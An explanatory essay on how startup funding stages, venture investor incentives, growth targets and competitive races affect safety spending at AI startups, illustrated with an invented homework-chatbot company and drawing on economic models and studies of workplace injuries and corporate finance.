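# How funding stage and investor incentives affect safety investment at AI startups

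## How startups raise money and what counts as safety spending

Safety investment is the money, staff time, computing power or forgone revenue that a company spends to prevent harm from its product. For a company that sells artificial intelligence, the harm might be a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, or a model that helps a criminal write malware. A young company pays for this work almost entirely with other people's money, because it has little or no profit of its own. Its funding stage is how far it has gone in raising that money. Startups begin with a seed round, followed by rounds called Series A, Series B and so on, and a few eventually list on a stock market. It is an open question whether funding stage and what investors want affect how much an AI startup spends on safety. No single study settles this, and the evidence comes from economic theory, other industries, social media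 companies that grew on the same kind of money, and the limited record of AI startups themselves.

### From seed round to stock market

Quillon, an invented example, is a company with two founders that sells families a monthly subscription to a homework chatbot. The chatbot runs on a larger firm's language model. Quillon is a smaller AI developer, meaning any company other than the few that train the most capable models, whether it trains its own model or builds on someone else's.

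Founders first raise money from friends, wealthy individuals known as angel investors, and perhaps a small fund. Most of these backers sign a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which they pay now and receive shares once a later investor has set a price. A few instead make a loan that turns into shares at the same point. Neither arrangement normally includes a board seat. Some 3,000 American startups raised $2.3 billion this way in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* (2026), and AI companies took half of it. Carta sells software for tracking who owns a startup's shares, and its figures cover only its own customers.

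At the seed round proper, Quillon sells shares at a fixed price, probably to a venture capital fund. Such a fund pools outside money, much of it from pension funds and university endowments, to buy shares in many startups, and must return cash to its backers, usually within about ten years. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes the standard arrangement, which economists call staged financing. Instead of funding the whole business plan at once, the fund provides enough cash for the company to operate for roughly 12 to 24 months, a period called its runway, and agrees with the founders on milestones to reach in that time. When the cash runs low, the fund may invest again, but it has no duty to, and other investors notice if it declines.

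Walker (2026), in *Carta Data LinkedIn*, gives median round sizes from more than 1,000 rounds that software companies raised in the first half of 2026 or shortly before. Peter Walker, who runs Carta's research team, guesses that at least half of these companies are AI businesses. The last column below compounds his figures from round to round, ignoring any new shares issued to staff between rounds.

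| Round | Cash raised | Value of the whole company | Share sold | Left to founders, staff and pre-seed backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% | 82% |
| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% | 67% |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million | 12% | 59% |
| Series C | nearly $40 million | $391 million | just under 10% | about 53% |
| Series D | $63 million | $789 million | 8% | about 49% |

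The funds get preferred stock, while founders and staff hold common stock. Preferred stock carries a liquidation preference, typically equal to the sum invested, which its holders collect in a sale before common stockholders get anything. A modest sale can therefore repay investors in full and leave founders with very little. Suppose Quillon has raised a median seed round and a median Series A, $18.5 million in all, and sells for $20 million. The funds take $18.5 million and everyone else shares $1.5 million. If it sold for $200 million, the funds would do better to give up the preference and convert to common stock. Their stake of about a third would bring them some $66 million and leave $134 million for everyone else. Participating preferred stock, a harsher version, would give the funds their preference plus a third of what remains, about $78 million in the same sale. Carta's *State of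 Private Markets* (2026) reports that the use of participation rights is near a multi-year low.

Investors also get a say in running the company. The fund that leads a round can usually appoint a director, and the others may get an observer's seat or a right to information. Founders often keep a majority of the board after the first round, but later rounds dilute their shares and enlarge the board, and investors end up in control at most startups. Founders keep control more often today than in earlier decades, Broughman and Wansley add, and some funds promise never to remove a founder. Contracts can also let investors veto certain decisions, such as a sale below a set price. Directors approve changes to the business plan and significant commercial deals. If Quillon's founders decided to stop serving children under 13 because the chatbot handled them badly, they would probably have to persuade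 a board that includes their investors.

The usual advice is to expect a new round every 18 to 24 months. That is consistent with the median wait of 1.9 years between seed and Series A in the last quarter of 2025, which Walker (2026) reported in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*. But many startups take longer. In *Ignore Headlines About Startups Raising A Rounds in Six Months* (2025), Walker reported that 15% of the startups that had reached Series A by October of that year had done so within a year of their seed round, while 39% had taken three years or more. He advised founders to make seed money last 1,000 days. Many companies never reach Series A. Of those that raised seed money in early 2021, when capital was plentiful, 32.7% had raised a Series A two years later, according to Carta's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation*.

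Quillon must show investors different things at each funding stage. Seed investors may settle for a prototype and a convincing team. Carta's *Seed Rounds Close at Zero ARR and at 3.6 Million ARR* describes rounds for companies with no revenue and for companies with $3.6 million a year. By Series A, revenue counts for much more. The median company at that stage had $2.8 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) in 2025, up from roughly $1 million in 2021, according to Silicon Valley Bank data that Walker (2026) cites in *1M ARR No Longer Gets You Series A Meetings in 2025*. To reach the 2025 median, Quillon would need about 15,500 families paying $15 a month. Investors and managers judge progress by growth metrics, which are measured targets such as daily users, retention or revenue. None of these fundraising benchmarks measures harm.

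AI companies now take most of the venture money in the United States. Their share rose from 50.9% in 2024 to 65.4% in 2025, according to the industry's trade association, NVCA (2026). The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) puts it at 82.7% of $515.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Very little of this money reaches a company like Quillon. Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of all venture dollars in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in one round.

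Valuations have also risen at earlier stages. In that half-year, the median AI startup at Series A was valued at $83 million before the new investment, compared with $44 million for other startups. Analysts at PitchBook and NVCA warn that companies that raised money at high valuations on short timetables must now grow fast or risk a "down round", in which new shares sell for less than the last ones did.

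If all goes well, Quillon lists on the stock market. Its preferred stock then normally converts to common stock, most of the private vetoes lapse, and the company must publish accounts. The founders may still keep control through shares with extra votes, which Broughman and Wansley find in around 30% of recent venture-backed listings. Few companies get this far. In the third quarter of 2026, 18 companies went public, while PitchBook and NVCA counted 992 private companies valued at $1 billion or more.

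### What safety money buys

Social platforms have done this kind of work for longer than AI companies. They call it trust and safety, and it includes writing rules, handling abuse reports and designing protections for users. TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*, a guide from the field's professional association, starts with policy staff, who write the rules, and enforcement staff, including moderators, who apply them. A mature platform adds engineers who build the moderators' tools, trainers, analysts who measure how much abuse gets through, investigators who look for new kinds of abuse, and people who answer police requests. A small company buys some of this from outside suppliers. At the smallest companies, the owner or a single employee does all of it as the need arises, and may keep no record of the decisions.

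Much of the safety work at an AI company happens before release. Staff or outside testers try to make the model misbehave, and when they succeed, engineers retrain it or rewrite its instructions. After release, filters check what users type and what the model answers, and the company looks across many conversations for signs of abuse or distress. Security protects users' data from intruders, as well as the models if the company trains its own. Quillon gets some protection from the firm whose model it uses, but that firm has not tested a homework tutor with anxious thirteen-year-olds.

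Safety spending also includes two costs that never appear on an invoice. A company loses revenue when it turns down a customer whose plans look dangerous or holds back a launch until tests are finished, and a delay also uses up runway. A median seed round gives Quillon about $228,000 a month for 18 months. A two-month delay therefore costs about $456,000, a ninth of the round, before the late product has earned anything. Hiring one safety engineer at $20,000 a month (an invented figure that includes overheads) would shorten the runway from 18 months to about 16.5. After a median Series A, the company can spend $800,000 a month, of which the same engineer would take up 2.5%.

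### Cheap signals and costly actions

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real company, because private companies seldom disclose their budgets and listed ones rarely report safety spending separately. Researchers and journalists use headcounts instead, but these are hard to compare because some companies count only employees while others include contractors who review posts for an outside firm. Companies also disagree about which jobs count as safety work, and TSPA notes that some of the functions on its list sit in other departments at some companies. A startup with no safety staff may still have a founder who spends much of the week on safety. Some safety work would also be worth doing for commercial reasons, since a filter that stops an AI tutor from swearing at children also keeps their parents subscribing.

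Even when safety spending is counted accurately, the trend can depend on whether it is measured in total or per user. Suppose Quillon grows from 20,000 users with two safety staff to a million users with ten. It spends five times as much on safety but has a tenth as many safety staff per user. People can accurately cite the first figure to argue that growth helps safety and the second to dispute it. The per-user figure is usually more relevant to whether users are safer, although good software can let one person protect many more people than before.

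A page of AI principles is a cheap signal, because it takes only a few days to write and a company that intends to ignore it can publish it as easily as one that means it. A costly action uses up money, time, computing power or revenue that the company could have put to another use, so a company that cares little about safety has a reason to avoid it. Examples include postponing a profitable launch and paying moderators through a bad quarter. A cheap signal can later lead to a costly action. A company gives up nothing when it publishes a promise to stop selling a model that fails a test, but if the model fails and the company keeps its word, it gives up a great deal of revenue.

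How heavy a cost is also depends on a startup's funding stage. A $100,000 outside audit would be a serious sacrifice for Quillon after its seed round but a minor expense after Series D. A costly action is good evidence of what a company is willing to give up, but it doesn't show whether the measure works. An expensive measure can still be useless, while a cheap one, such as switching off private messages for children by default, may prevent a lot of harm.

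### Two rival expectations

On one view, companies spend on safety when they can afford to. A seed-stage founder who handles abuse reports alone would gladly hire someone to help but doesn't have the money. Each funding round lengthens the runway and makes a safety engineer's salary a smaller share of the budget, so safety investment should rise with funding stage and fall when cash runs short.

The other view is that a large round at a high price could make a company less careful, even though it has more money, because of the growth it must then achieve. By Walker's medians, a startup that has just closed its Series A must roughly double in value before the Series B money goes in, and it has perhaps two years to do so. Walker writes in *Speed From Seed to Series A Matters More Than Founders Think* that a founder who takes venture capital should be ready to go through the stages "at a sprint".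 The deadline gives the company a reason to drop a safeguard that slows sign-ups or delays a launch, however much cash it has.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of safety investment. Capital pays for moderators, testers and security engineers. Pressure to grow most strongly discourages startups from refusing customers, postponing launches or making design choices that leave a product less compelling. A startup that tripled its safety staff after a Series B would show an improvement if measured by headcount alone, even if it shipped a product that same year that those staff wanted to hold back.

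## What economic theory predicts at each funding stage

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, drew on economic theory because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. A company pays for precautions now, while the benefits are uncertain and come later, and much of the harm from an unsafe product falls on other people. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little. They also have a reason to spend more, because a risky product can damage their reputation and their users' trust.

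This reasoning applies to companies of every size, but five narrower arguments predict how the incentive changes as a startup raises money. Most of them assume that the company cares only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield often make the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They consider it implausible but useful, because it shows something close to the worst case. Founders and employees who care about the people using their product will usually want more safety than the arithmetic below suggests.

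### Companies too poor to pay for the harm

A company is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it may cause. The threat of a lawsuit deters such a company less because it can lose only what it has. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $1 million on testing to cut the chance of a $200 million harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm (probability times size) would fall from $4 million to $2 million, so testing would save society twice what it costs. But a company with $10 million of assets can lose no more than $10 million. Testing would reduce its expected loss only from $200,000 to $100,000, so the company won't pay for it. It would do so only once its assets exceed $100 million, because cutting the risk by one percentage point would then save it more than $1 million.

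A company with assets *y* spends *x* on precautions and has a probability *p(x)* of causing an accident with harm *L*. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible, but a company with assets below *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Shavell proves that such a company takes no care when its assets are low enough, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

This is the result under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court treats the $1 million test as sufficient care, a company that runs the test is not liable. Testing then eliminates the 2% chance of losing everything instead of halving it, so it is worth paying for once the company's assets exceed $50 million.

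It is unclear whether a startup's assets include only its cash or also the value of its shares, which a ruinous judgment would destroy. If only cash counts, a startup that raises a median round has less than $100 million, even at Series D. On Walker's medians, the shares are worth more than $50 million by Series A and more than $100 million by Series B. Share value overstates what is at stake, however, if the founders could take their staff and ideas and start again under another name.

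Either way, the argument predicts little care at the seed stage and more later on. But it assumes that the possible harm stays the same size. If Quillon grew from 20,000 users to a million between its seed round and its Series B, it could harm 50 times as many people, while the median startup's value rises only about eightfold. A growing company could therefore become less able to pay for the harm it might do. Shavell also points out that companies with few assets may enter risky businesses they should avoid, and have less reason to buy liability insurance.

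Reputation gives even a poor company something to lose. Parents can cancel their subscriptions, and investors can refuse to fund the next round, long before a court reaches a verdict. This makes early-stage companies look less reckless, but theory still predicts that they will take more risks than later-stage ones, because a reputation usually becomes more valuable as a company grows. Reputation encourages safety only if buyers can tell which products are unsafe. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, since even specialists have trouble predicting how complex AI systems will fail. Customers might learn from accidents after release, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible. They may also care less about harm to people who don't use the product.

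### Two months or two days

Hiring a safety specialist shortens a company's runway far more when its budget is small. If a startup with $3 million for 18 months hires one at $250,000 a year, its money runs out after 16 months. A company with $150 million for 24 months loses about two days of runway by making the same hire.

Hiring the specialist shortens the startup's runway by two months, which can decide whether it survives. Broughman and Wansley cite research from 2011 that found a median gap of 14 months between venture rounds. A startup on that schedule would have four months to spare without the specialist and two with her. Walker gives a more recent median of 1.9 years from seed to Series A. That is longer than the startup's entire runway, so a typical founder would already be looking for costs to cut.

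The calculation assumes that the specialist brings in no money. If her work persuaded an extra 1,400 families to pay Quillon $15 a month, it would cover her cost. Hiring her could also lengthen the runway if a school district refused to buy from a company that couldn't answer its questions about security and child protection. But such customers tend to arrive after a company has a product to show them, and her salary starts when she is hired.

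The calculation also treats safety as a fixed cost. That is reasonable for writing a policy or testing a model before launch, but not for reading abuse reports, which increase with the number of users. A company that can afford a specialist may still choose not to hire one.

### Funds that need one enormous success

Venture capital funds depend on a few investments to produce most of their gains, a pattern called power-law returns. Broughman and Wansley cite data from one large backer of venture funds, in which about 6% of investments generated about 60% of the returns. Fund managers typically keep 20% of the profits and share none of the losses, which makes large gambles more attractive to them.

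Suppose Quillon's board must choose between two plans. The careful plan has a 20% chance of making the company worth $200 million, and the fast plan has an 8% chance of making it worth $1 billion. If either plan fails, the company is worthless. On average the careful plan is worth $40 million and the fast one $80 million, so a fund with shares in dozens of companies prefers the fast one. The fast plan also does $50 million of expected harm to outsiders, perhaps because Quillon opens the chatbot to young children before anyone has tested it with them. That harm reduces the fast plan's value to society to $30 million, $10 million less than the careful plan's.

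The founders may also dislike the fast plan, if only out of self-interest, because most of their wealth is in one company and the fast plan is much more likely to leave them with nothing. To represent this reluctance, Broughman and Wansley value a founder's payout at its square root, so that each extra million matters less than the one before. By that formula, a founder who owns a quarter of Quillon and has no other wealth would value the careful plan the same as a guaranteed $2 million, and the fast plan the same as a guaranteed $1.6 million.

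Investors have several ways to persuade a founder to take more risk, and one is the liquidation preference. In Broughman and Wansley's example, a startup raises $20 million from a venture fund and chooses between a low-risk plan worth $33 million on average and a high-risk plan worth $50 million on average that fails completely half the time. The founder picks the low-risk plan if the fund holds common stock. If the fund holds participating preferred stock, the fund takes most or all of the proceeds in three of the low-risk plan's four possible outcomes, so the founder switches to the high-risk plan.

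The fund can also offer cash through a secondary sale, in which a founder sells some of her own shares before the company goes public or is sold. Suppose Quillon's investors offer the founder $1 million for 1.25% of the company, on the understanding that she follows the fast plan. The fast plan is now worth about $4.6 million to her under the square-root formula, and she accepts. Funds may also promise to keep a founder in charge if growth slows, or to help her find a job if the company fails. They seldom put these promises in a contract, so founders have to rely on a fund's reputation for keeping its promises.

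Some investors say openly what kind of management they want. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, advises fast-growing startups to "let fires burn", meaning that they should put off dealing with long-term risks until these threaten the company's survival. He sets a limit, saying that a first product should embarrass its makers but not get them indicted. The chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits recalled that when he told an investor on his board that he planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014, the investor replied that the target should be five times higher. Broughman and Wansley report that Zenefits also knowingly let salespeople sell insurance without licences, and they see this as the kind of problem that startups ignore under pressure to hit milestones. Startups can just as easily put off dealing with gradual harm to outsiders.

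Under the monitor model, an older theory that the economist William Sahlman began to develop in 1990, investors might act as a safeguard. They take board seats, release money in stages and replace weak founders to prevent waste. An experienced director might also notice a danger that a first-time founder had missed. Broughman and Wansley doubt that funds still monitor this closely. They cite figures showing that investors controlled 37.3% of startup boards after Series A in 2002 but only 10.1% in 2017. The venture funds that backed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that stole billions of dollars from its customers, took no board seats.

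Even investors who monitor a company diligently do so to protect the fund's money. If Quillon had to pay for the full $50 million of harm, the fast plan would be worth less to its investors than the careful one, and they would have a financial reason to reject it. But the fast plan leaves Quillon worthless, and so unable to pay, 92% of the time. Power-law investing and the judgment-proof problem therefore reinforce each other. Less monitoring could still improve safety at some companies, because a cautious founder who controls her board can refuse to take the gamble. Not every gamble endangers the public, either, since a startup might stake everything on a slow, expensive product whose main attraction is its safety.

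Broughman and Wansley expect investors to favour high-risk plans at every stage before a sale or listing. The pressure on safety is probably greatest after Series A, when the company has enough users to cause serious harm and a high valuation to justify. It should ease after a listing, as the funds sell their shares to investors who don't need a tenfold gain.

### Paying one manager for growth and safety

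Growth targets also affect how employees spend their time. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well, partly because most jobs involve several tasks, some much harder to measure than others. A homeowner can easily check how fast a contractor works but may not discover poor workmanship for years. A bonus for speed would encourage the contractor to neglect quality, so the homeowner may do better to pay a flat fee.

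A product manager at Quillon could be in the contractor's position. She has 50 hours a week to divide between attracting users and reading complaints about how the chatbot treats anxious children. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to neglect either task, and she spends ten hours on complaints because the founders ask her to. Quillon then introduces a bonus for new users that works out to $50 for each hour she spends on growth. Reading complaints now costs her $500 a week in forgone bonus, and a larger bonus would cost her more.

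The problem disappears if the two tasks support each other. If fewer frightening answers keep more families subscribing, for example, a bonus for keeping subscribers also rewards some safety work. Many employees would also read the complaints without extra pay. If neither is true, a company can try to measure safety directly, but a manager with a target for reducing complaints can meet it by making the complaint form hard to find.

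Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the work so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A company of eight people can rarely do that. Flat salaries don't fully solve the problem either, because investors judge the whole company by its growth metrics, much as Quillon judges its product manager. A director who asks about complaints at every board meeting would help, which is one way an investor's monitoring could protect users.

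A seed-stage founder is responsible for both growth and safety, but she has few formal targets and hears many of the complaints herself. Growth targets are likely to draw the most effort away from safety in the growth rounds, when a company hires managers to meet numerical targets and may not yet have a separate safety team. A listed company can afford such a team, but the team will achieve little if the managers with growth targets still decide when products launch.

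### Racing against rivals

A founder with patient investors and sensible pay policies may still cut safety work because a competitor is about to launch. Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, describe how this could lead to a race to the bottom. The first company to offer a new kind of AI system may gain scarce staff, data and customers who find it costly to switch. Each company therefore has a reason to move resources from safety to speed. If they all do so, their relative positions barely change, but their products are more dangerous.

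Suppose two homework-chatbot companies must each decide whether to test properly or rush. If both test, each earns $10 million, and if both rush, each earns $4 million. If only one rushes, it earns $12 million and the other earns $1 million. Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both test than if both rush. Now suppose parents avoid an untested product when a tested one is available, so a company that rushes alone earns only $8 million. A company can then expect to earn more by testing if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will test too.

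Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and this example changes one of them, the gain from being careless while others are careful. The other four are that companies trust one another, gain more when everyone is careful, lose less by being careful alone, and suffer more when nobody is careful. Cooperation is easier to sustain when companies deal with each other repeatedly. Drug companies also benefit from being first, but regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling dangerous drugs expensive. Being first is sometimes a disadvantage because later entrants can copy what worked, and Askell and colleagues accept that the argument is much weaker in such markets.

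*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the largest AI developers divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Giving each company more resources, such as capital, always brings the technology sooner but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market.

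Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, a disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels only restraint can. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies value future profits less, or when they can hide their progress from each other. The model doesn't include funding, but a startup with six months of cash left has good reason to care more about the next few months than about profits in ten years. If it does, racing would be more likely.

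*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule designed to maximise the developers' joint payoff would stretch this period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. One developer that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, so the results illustrate how competition works and are not forecasts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

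In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who played a simplified race made more unsafe choices when they were behind. This exploratory finding suggests that a smaller developer trying to catch up could be more tempted to cut corners on safety than the leader.

These models of the largest developers only partly fit a company like Quillon. An accident with a homework chatbot wouldn't destroy Quillon's competitors, and might even bring them new customers. Small developers therefore lack the shared fear of disaster that produces restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

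On the other hand, competition may make their products safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several companies that build competing products on one supplier's language model. Accidents such as toxic replies or bad legal advice cost these companies money through fines or lost reputation. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so the companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, accident costs rise with sales, so a given improvement in safety saves a larger company more. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and assumes that the companies using the language model pay for their accidents. Safety investment above the level that maximises industry profit may still be too little for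 the people harmed by accidents.

Investors who own shares in several rivals have another reason to discourage a race. A fund with equal stakes in the two homework companies would want both to test, because together they would earn $20 million if both tested, $13 million if one rushed and $8 million if both did. This could matter a great deal for the largest developers. In Gan's model, removing the contest for first place, before any other change, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. However, Gan doesn't model shareholders, and a fund would need real influence over every company to have this effect. Competition law also limits what rivals can agree through a common investor. Even an investor who owned the entire industry would have little financial reason to prevent harm that fell only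 on outsiders.

### Predictions by stage

The judgment-proof problem and short runways both suggest that startups will invest more in safety at later funding stages. Power-law returns and pay for growth imply that the most dangerous period comes in the middle, when a company has money but must grow quickly. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing startups that raise venture capital with similar ones that receive the same amount of money without a growth target, such as through a research grant. If lack of cash is the main obstacle, both groups should spend more on safety after receiving the money. If investor pressure matters more, the startups with grants should do more for safety, especially by delaying launches and turning away risky customers.

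| Argument | Seed | Growth rounds | After listing | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proof companies | Little care, because the company has little to lose | More care as assets rise, unless the possible harm rises faster | Most care, except over harms too large for the company to pay for | A reputation worth protecting |
| Short runway | Few or no safety staff | More staff after each round, with cuts when cash runs low | Cost is rarely the obstacle | Customers who pay for safety |
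| Power-law returns | Investors choose plans with enormous potential, but there are few users to harm | Strongest pressure to take risks | Less pressure as venture funds sell their shares | Investors who monitor, if the company would pay for the harm |
| Pay for measured growth | One founder does both jobs, with few formal targets | Strongest distortion, as managers with targets arrive before a safety team | A separate team is affordable but may lack power over launches | Directors who ask about safety, or safety work that keeps customers |
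| Racing | Strong if being first matters | Strong among close, well-funded rivals | Weaker for a clear leader, but still strong among close rivals | Customers who avoid unsafe products, or investors who own several rivals |

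## Statistical studies of company finances and safety

The best-measured evidence on whether a company's finances affect safety comes from factories, warehouses and shops. American employers covered by federal safety law must log any injury that needs more than first aid. Economists can match these logs to the accounts of the companies that own the workplaces and follow each workplace for years as its owner's finances change. Most of these companies are large and publicly traded, so they differ from AI startups in many ways.

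### When cash runs short

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 listed companies between 2002 and 2009. The average workplace had 353 employees and about four recorded injuries a year for every 100 employees. Companies rarely keep track of what they spend on safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries instead. Much of the spending goes on maintenance, training and supervision, which a manager can cut without anything going wrong for a while. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

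Cohn and Wardlaw looked first at debt. Interest payments use up cash, and a company that already owes a lot has trouble raising more. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries per hour worked were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day's work were 6.5% higher. (A 22-point rise is one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely companies in a sample differ.) These effects are modest, but larger than existing estimates of how much injuries change when federal inspectors penalise a plant.

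Debt and injuries could be linked even if debt doesn't cause injuries. For example, heavy machinery is dangerous and also makes good collateral for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore compared each workplace with itself in other years, and allowed for changes that affected its whole industry or state. Injuries followed past debt but were unrelated to future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself, which weakened that part of their case.

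For stronger evidence, the study used three events that raised or lowered some companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety. It paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injuries changed. The table scales the results to a gain or loss of cash equal to 14.6% of a company's assets, which is one standard deviation of yearly cash flow.

| Event | Which companies it affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
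|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer | In one of two models, the effect is not statistically significant when the pairs come from the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due just as lenders stopped lending | 11.9% more | Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis |
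| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers, which had more money for their other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil companies |

The actual changes were smaller. In the tax holiday, the foreign profits averaged about 4% of assets and injuries fell by about 2.4%, which Cohn and Wardlaw scaled up to 8.7%. Their figure for the crisis may be too high, because the coefficient they quote implies an increase nearer 9%. Still, the three events affected largely different companies and all three results were in the same direction, so a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern each time.

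A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate also preceded a 6.1% fall in its value, or very roughly $99,000 per injury. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that bad management could cause both. But if injuries really cost that much, companies short of cash are cutting safety work that would eventually have paid for itself. A startup with a short runway could easily make the same choice.

### Why an earlier study found indebted companies safer

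Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* analysed 5,492 inspections of 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. Companies with higher profit margins had fewer serious violations of federal safety standards, which fits the later findings about cash. But companies with more debt also had fewer serious violations, especially if they were unprofitable. Golbe and Filer suggest that lenders may closely monitor indebted companies, or that managers of companies close to bankruptcy may take extra care to avoid costs that would push the company into it.

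One likely reason the results conflict is that a violation is different from an injury. The standards are largely detailed specifications for machinery and procedures. A company short of money might keep the guards on its saws, which an inspector can see, but cut training and let tired crews work longer shifts. It would then have fewer violations and more injuries. An AI startup could similarly keep its published safety policy up to date while cutting the testing that supports it.

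The statistical methods also differ. In Golbe and Filer's simpler models, more debt generally went with more violations. The relationship reversed when they added "random effects", which allow some plants to be permanently more hazardous than others but assume that these hazards are unrelated to the owner's debt. Golbe and Filer infer from their results that hazardous plants tend to belong to indebted companies, which conflicts with that assumption. Cohn and Wardlaw don't need this assumption because they compare each workplace with itself over time, so their study is better evidence on debt, although neither study rules out every other explanation.

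Research on harm to customers is mixed too. Cohn and Wardlaw cite studies in which airlines with lower profit margins had more serious accidents and companies with more debt were more likely to recall products. Golbe and Filer cite an airline study that found little connection between profits and safety, and a study of nuclear power plants that found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety.

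### Pressure to hit a target

A company with plenty of cash may still cut safety spending to reach a profit target. Analysts forecast the earnings of listed companies, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even narrowly. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 were one cent per share below the forecast.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used a sample of 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 to compare those that met or narrowly beat their earnings forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Earlier research had shown that companies in the first group were more likely to have manipulated their results, for example by cutting spending. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel reported that the injury rate was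 roughly 12% higher in the first group. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%, depending on the comparison. The median rate of recorded injuries was about one employee in 24 in the first group and one in 27 in the second.

Among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending or where each worker produced more. This suggests that some companies saved on training and supervision while others made people work faster or longer. Narrowly meeting a forecast is only a rough sign of pressure, because some companies do so by luck and others miss despite the same pressure. Misclassifying these companies would probably make the measured effect too small.

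The effect was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Pressure to hit a target therefore seems to do less damage when someone holds the company responsible for harm soon after it happens.

*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) links pressure to meet profit targets with the loss of cash. It covers 13 increases and 20 cuts in state corporate tax rates. In the year after a tax increase, injuries rose by 6% relative to workplaces in states where taxes stayed the same, and by 9.4% relative to workplaces just across the state border. The average tax increase was only 0.8 percentage points, or $80,000 a year for a company earning $10 million in the state. A loss of that size seems unlikely to leave a large company unable to afford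 safety. Managers' desire to protect reported profits may better explain the rise in injuries, and the effect was larger at companies that barely met their forecasts.

Tax cuts did not reduce injuries, unlike the tax holiday, which involved much larger sums. Managers may give a small amount of extra cash to shareholders or spend it on other projects, but a small loss forces them to cut something.

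A private equity buyout changes a company's debt and its targets at once. An investment firm acquires the whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it later at a profit. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw studied buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007 in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2020). They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

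Injuries at the acquired companies fell by 11.1% to 15.0%, or three to five fewer a year at an average workplace of 448 people, even though debt alone should have increased them. The decline began in the second year, which is consistent with new ways of working taking time to have an effect. Federal inspectors also became less likely to find violations, which suggests that the companies were not just recording fewer injuries.

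The fall in workplace injuries after a buyout was larger at companies that many analysts had followed beforehand, and at those whose big shareholders had traded often. It was smaller where the buyers had borrowed more, although this estimate is imprecise. Both findings are consistent with debt and pressure to meet earnings targets each making workplaces more dangerous. A former private equity executive told the researchers that new owners sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, and added that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment".

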